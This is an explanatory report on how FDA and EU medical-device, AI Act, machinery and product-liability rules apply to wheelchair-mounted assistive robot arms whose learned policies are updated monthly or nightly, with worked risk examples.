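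Jaco is a class I device. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Jaco* (2024) lists it under the product code for powered hand components, which FDA's *TPLC* database page places under the regulation for external limb prosthetic components (21 CFR 890.3420). Manufacturers of these components normally don't need a 510(k). The June 2026 text of eCFR's *External limb prosthetic component* also exempts them from quality-system rules other than those on records and complaints. But other FDA rules require design controls for class I devices automated with software, and it isn't obvious whether a robot arm is exempt from that requirement.

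The category is an odd fit for Jaco, which is bolted to a wheelchair, because it covers the parts of a prosthesis. The listing is also not a ruling that every assistive arm belongs in that category.

The feeding robot Obi is also in class I, as a "daily activity assist device", which the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) describes as a modified adaptor or utensil, such as one for dressing, grooming or eating. Obi's product sheet lists the robot as exempt from the 510(k). *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device* (Fairman, 2026), a study run by Obi's maker, reports no adverse events among 15 people with severe arm impairments who tried the newest model at home for a week. With so few users, the true chance of an adverse event in a week could still be as high as 18%.

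A class I device can still cause serious harm. In 2024, Kinova had to correct all 949 Jaco arms worldwide because a damaged coating could start a fire if it touched a wheelchair with an electrical leak. FDA's *Assistive Arm Correction* classifies this as the most serious type of recall and reports no injuries.

### Whether a learned policy ends the exemption

Section 890.9, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Medicine Devices* (2017), limits the exemption from the 510(k) to devices with "existing or reasonably foreseeable characteristics" of devices of their type already on sale. A manufacturer must submit a 510(k) if the device has a different intended use or operates with "a different fundamental scientific technology". One example in the regulation is a surgical instrument that cuts with a laser instead of a blade.

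A manufacturer could argue that the examples concern how a device physically works, and that a vision-language-action model (VLA) leaves the motors, joints and gripper unchanged. FDA could reply that users steer Jaco through their wheelchair's controls, while a VLA generates the movements itself and can fail in ways that joystick-controlled arms do not. FDA would probably have a stronger case under the wording about foreseeable characteristics, because it would not have to show that the underlying science is different. FDA doesn't appear to have published a decision on this question.

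The closest precedent is the DEKA arm, a powered prosthesis. According to FDA's *Medical Devices; Physical Medicine Devices; Classification of the Upper Extremity Prosthesis* (2016), FDA found in May 2012 that the arm was not substantially equivalent to any other device, which put it in class III by default. DEKA requested a new classification in June 2012, and FDA moved the arm to class II in May 2014. The law allows 120 days for such a decision, but this one took nearly 23 months.

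FDA lists unintended motion first among the risks of the DEKA arm. Its special controls for the arm include a software hazard analysis, tests of commands and safeguards under worst-case conditions, and studies of how people use the arm. Manufacturers of similar prostheses must submit a 510(k).

FDA defined this category by the arm's several powered joints and its electronic inputs. A policy that generates its own movements near someone's face seems at least as good a reason for review as those features. The analogy is imperfect because the wearer steers a DEKA arm and the category covers only prostheses. But FDA would probably start from similar tests if it decided to review a VLA-driven arm.

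### Change control plans

A device cleared through a 510(k) needs a new submission for any software change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or that makes a major change to its intended use. Correcting a misspelled menu wouldn't need one, but retraining a VLA usually would because it can change every movement the arm makes.

With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can have such changes reviewed in advance. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts. For an assistive arm, they might contain the following:

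1. **Planned changes.** The supplier will retrain the policy on new recordings once a month. The tasks, cameras, speed limits and force limits stay the same.
2. **Test protocol.** The supplier specifies how it will collect data and run the tests, and which results a new version must reach for each task. The FDA Group, a consultancy, also lists user training and monitoring after release.
3. **Impact assessment.** The supplier weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk that training on mugs makes feeding worse.

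FDA reviews the predetermined change control plan together with the device. As Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the manufacturer can then release each change the plan covers without a new marketing application. According to Greenlight Guru's *FDA's Predetermined Change Control Plan*, a planned change should be specific and testable, and keep the device within its intended use. An update that helps the arm grasp mugs better could qualify. A promise that the policy will improve over time is too vague, and adding shaving to a feeding robot would probably change its intended use.

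The guidance applies only to devices that FDA reviews, so the manufacturer of an exempt arm has no submission to attach a plan to. If using a learned policy doesn't end the exemption, the manufacturer can replace the policy every month without showing FDA the new version or its test results.

### No authorised learned policy so far

The FDA does not seem to have authorised a learned manipulation policy for any assistive arm. Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA data, lists the DEKA arm as the only device authorised in its category. Jaco's listing covers an arm that its user steers, and Obi moves along fixed paths.

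Such an arm could still be on sale without an authorisation. A manufacturer that considered its arm exempt could add a learned policy without the change appearing in FDA's clearances. The same is true in Europe, where a class I arm needs no certificate from an outside body.

### The EU's medical device and AI rules

The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. A powered device is in class I unless a stricter rule covers it, and software that drives a device takes the device's class. Fairman reports that Obi3 is in class I in the EU as well. A wheelchair-mounted arm and its learned policy would probably also be in class I.

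Manufacturers of most class I devices declare conformity themselves, without a check before sale by a notified body (an independent organisation designated to assess products). They must still maintain a quality management system, technical documentation and a clinical evaluation, and account for design changes in all three. The US requires less of Jaco's category. Manufacturers of devices in the higher classes must also report substantial changes to the notified body and get some of them approved.

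The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, logging and human oversight. AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body to assess that device. A class I arm does not need this assessment, so a vision-language-action model (VLA) in one is exempt from these duties, even if it moves a fork towards somebody's mouth. In a class IIa arm, which does need the assessment, the same VLA would probably be high-risk, because the Act's 2024 definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers people.

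Under the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider then needs a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider described in advance don't count as substantial. These advance descriptions resemble FDA's change control plans, although an EU notified body would assess them.

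The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed these duties. The duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028, and those for the Act's separate list of high-risk uses on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a large update could bring an older arm under the Act.

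### Learned safety functions in machinery

From 20 January 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment for machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. A learned detector that stops the arm when the user winces performs a safety function, whereas a VLA that fetches cups does not. It is less clear whether the detector counts as self-evolving if engineers train it once and then freeze it.

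The Regulation also requires that self-evolving machines stay within a defined task and movement space, and that someone can correct them at all times. If the user of an arm cannot intervene, the manufacturer would have to explain who can correct it.

A medical device that is also a machine stays under the Medical Device Regulation, but it has to meet the machinery safety requirements where these are more specific. It apparently doesn't also need the machinery assessment. A household robot with a self-evolving wince detector would then need a third-party assessment, while the same robot sold as a class I medical device would not. The medical version seems to need the assessment more, since its buyers are more likely to be unable to step away.

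Under the AI Act's 2024 text, a machinery assessment would also make the detector high-risk. Omnibus negotiators discussed the overlap between the Act and product law, so a supplier of household robots should check the amended text. In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed reducing the overlap for medical devices.

### Liability for an update

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. That defence fails if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

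Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning and the specific needs of its intended users. An arm that stops safely only if the user reacts within half a second might be acceptable for most buyers but defective if sold to people who need three seconds.

A business that substantially modifies an arm outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it can itself be liable as a manufacturer. This could apply to a company that sells arms retrained with its own adapters. A relative who records demonstrations with the original manufacturer's tool is unlikely to count as a manufacturer.

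In the US, liability mostly depends on state law. A 510(k) clearance generally doesn't protect a manufacturer from claims, and the manufacturer of an exempt arm has no clearance to cite in its defense.

### One policy with monthly and nightly updates

Suppose a supplier has arms in 2,000 homes and updates their shared policy once a month. In one home, the arm also fine-tunes a small adapter every night on that day's recordings.

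| Legal position | Monthly update of the shared policy | Nightly fine-tuning in one home |
|---|---|---|
| US, exempt arm | No submission; the supplier keeps records and handles complaints | The same |
| US, arm authorised with a change control plan | Allowed if the update fits the plan and passes its tests | Allowed only if the plan covers changes that differ between homes |
| EU, class I arm | The supplier updates its own documentation; no outside check | The supplier has to assess the learning process and its limits before sale |
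| EU, class IIa or higher, from August 2028 | New AI Act assessment if the change is a substantial modification | The same, unless the original assessment covers the nightly learning |
| EU liability | The supplier is liable for a defective update | The supplier probably remains liable, because it supplied the training software |

FDA's guidance allows updates that differ from one device to another, which it calls local adaptations. Testing them is the harder problem, because a day's 20 requests are far too few to measure a failure rate, and the next night's training replaces the version being tested. A plan for nightly updates would therefore have to limit what the training can change. It could restrict the adapter to fetching objects, freeze the policy for movements near the face, and restore the previous version if the new one failed a simulated test before morning.

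The failure detector may also need recalibrating after either kind of update. Engineers can do this once a month. If the arm instead recalibrates its own detector every night, and the detector can stop the arm, the detector comes very close to being a self-evolving safety function under the Machinery Regulation. Keeping the stop channel and the force limits separate from anything that learns overnight would be simpler.

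The two schedules also expose users to mistakes differently. Suppose one new version in 20 is dangerously worse than the last, and testing fails to catch one in 20 of those. One update in 400 would then be a bad version that passes testing. With monthly updates, this would happen about once in 33 years, but the bad version would reach all 2,000 homes and stay in use for a month. If every home fine-tuned its own adapter nightly, about five homes would get a bad version each night.

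Average exposure to faults is the same whether homes share one version of the policy or each arm's policy is retrained nightly, provided the next night's training removes the fault. But a faulty shared version would cause many complaints at once, whereas five different faults in five homes could each be mistaken for bad luck. Nightly tests are also likely to be weaker, because no engineer sees the results.

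To investigate an injury, investigators need to know which version of the policy was moving the arm. An adapter with 20 million weights takes about 40 megabytes at two bytes per weight, so a year of nightly versions would fit in 15 gigabytes. A supplier has good reason to keep these versions, either itself or on the arm in the user's home, because under the new directive a court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

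### Delayed fixes and experiments on users

Manufacturers argue that review delays improvements. Medtech Insight's *FDA Formally Classifies Cardiac Surgery Device, Robotic Arm* links to an interview in which Dean Kamen, who invented the DEKA arm, said 18 months was too long to approve a novel device. The delay matters most when an update fixes a dangerous fault. For example, if the old policy scalds one user a month and reviewing the update takes six months, six users will be scalded during the review.

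The supplier can often remove a danger without retraining the policy. It can lower the speed limit, switch off hot drinks or restore an earlier version, all of which are easier to test than new weights. A change control plan can also cover foreseeable retraining in advance. A retrained policy that no longer spills tea may have become worse at feeding, so retraining isn't comparable to fitting protective pads, as Kinova did on Jaco arms. The need to avoid delay is a good reason to approve tighter limits quickly, but a weaker reason to release new weights without review.

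Critics argue that unreviewed updates turn users into test subjects. An overnight update can replace a policy the user knows with one that nobody has tried in their home. The user may be unable to stop the arm, and if they need it to drink, they can't simply leave it switched off. A supplier that uses the first few homes to find out whether a version is safe comes close to running a clinical investigation, which in the US requires ethics board approval and informed consent.

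No laboratory reproduces every kitchen, so the first real use of any version, reviewed or not, is partly a test. Keeping the old policy also exposes people to its known faults. Suppliers can raise both points in reply, but they are reasons for a staged release to volunteers, not a silent update for everyone. A reviewer cannot predict every failure in a particular bedroom, but can check that the supplier tested movements near the face separately and that the old version is easy to restore.

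Users should also be able to decline an update. The Product Liability Directive allows for this, because a manufacturer generally isn't liable for a missing safety update if it supplied the update and the owner chose not to install it. The supplier would still have to explain the fault clearly enough for the user to decide, and offer to lower the speed limit or disable a task for anyone who keeps the old policy.
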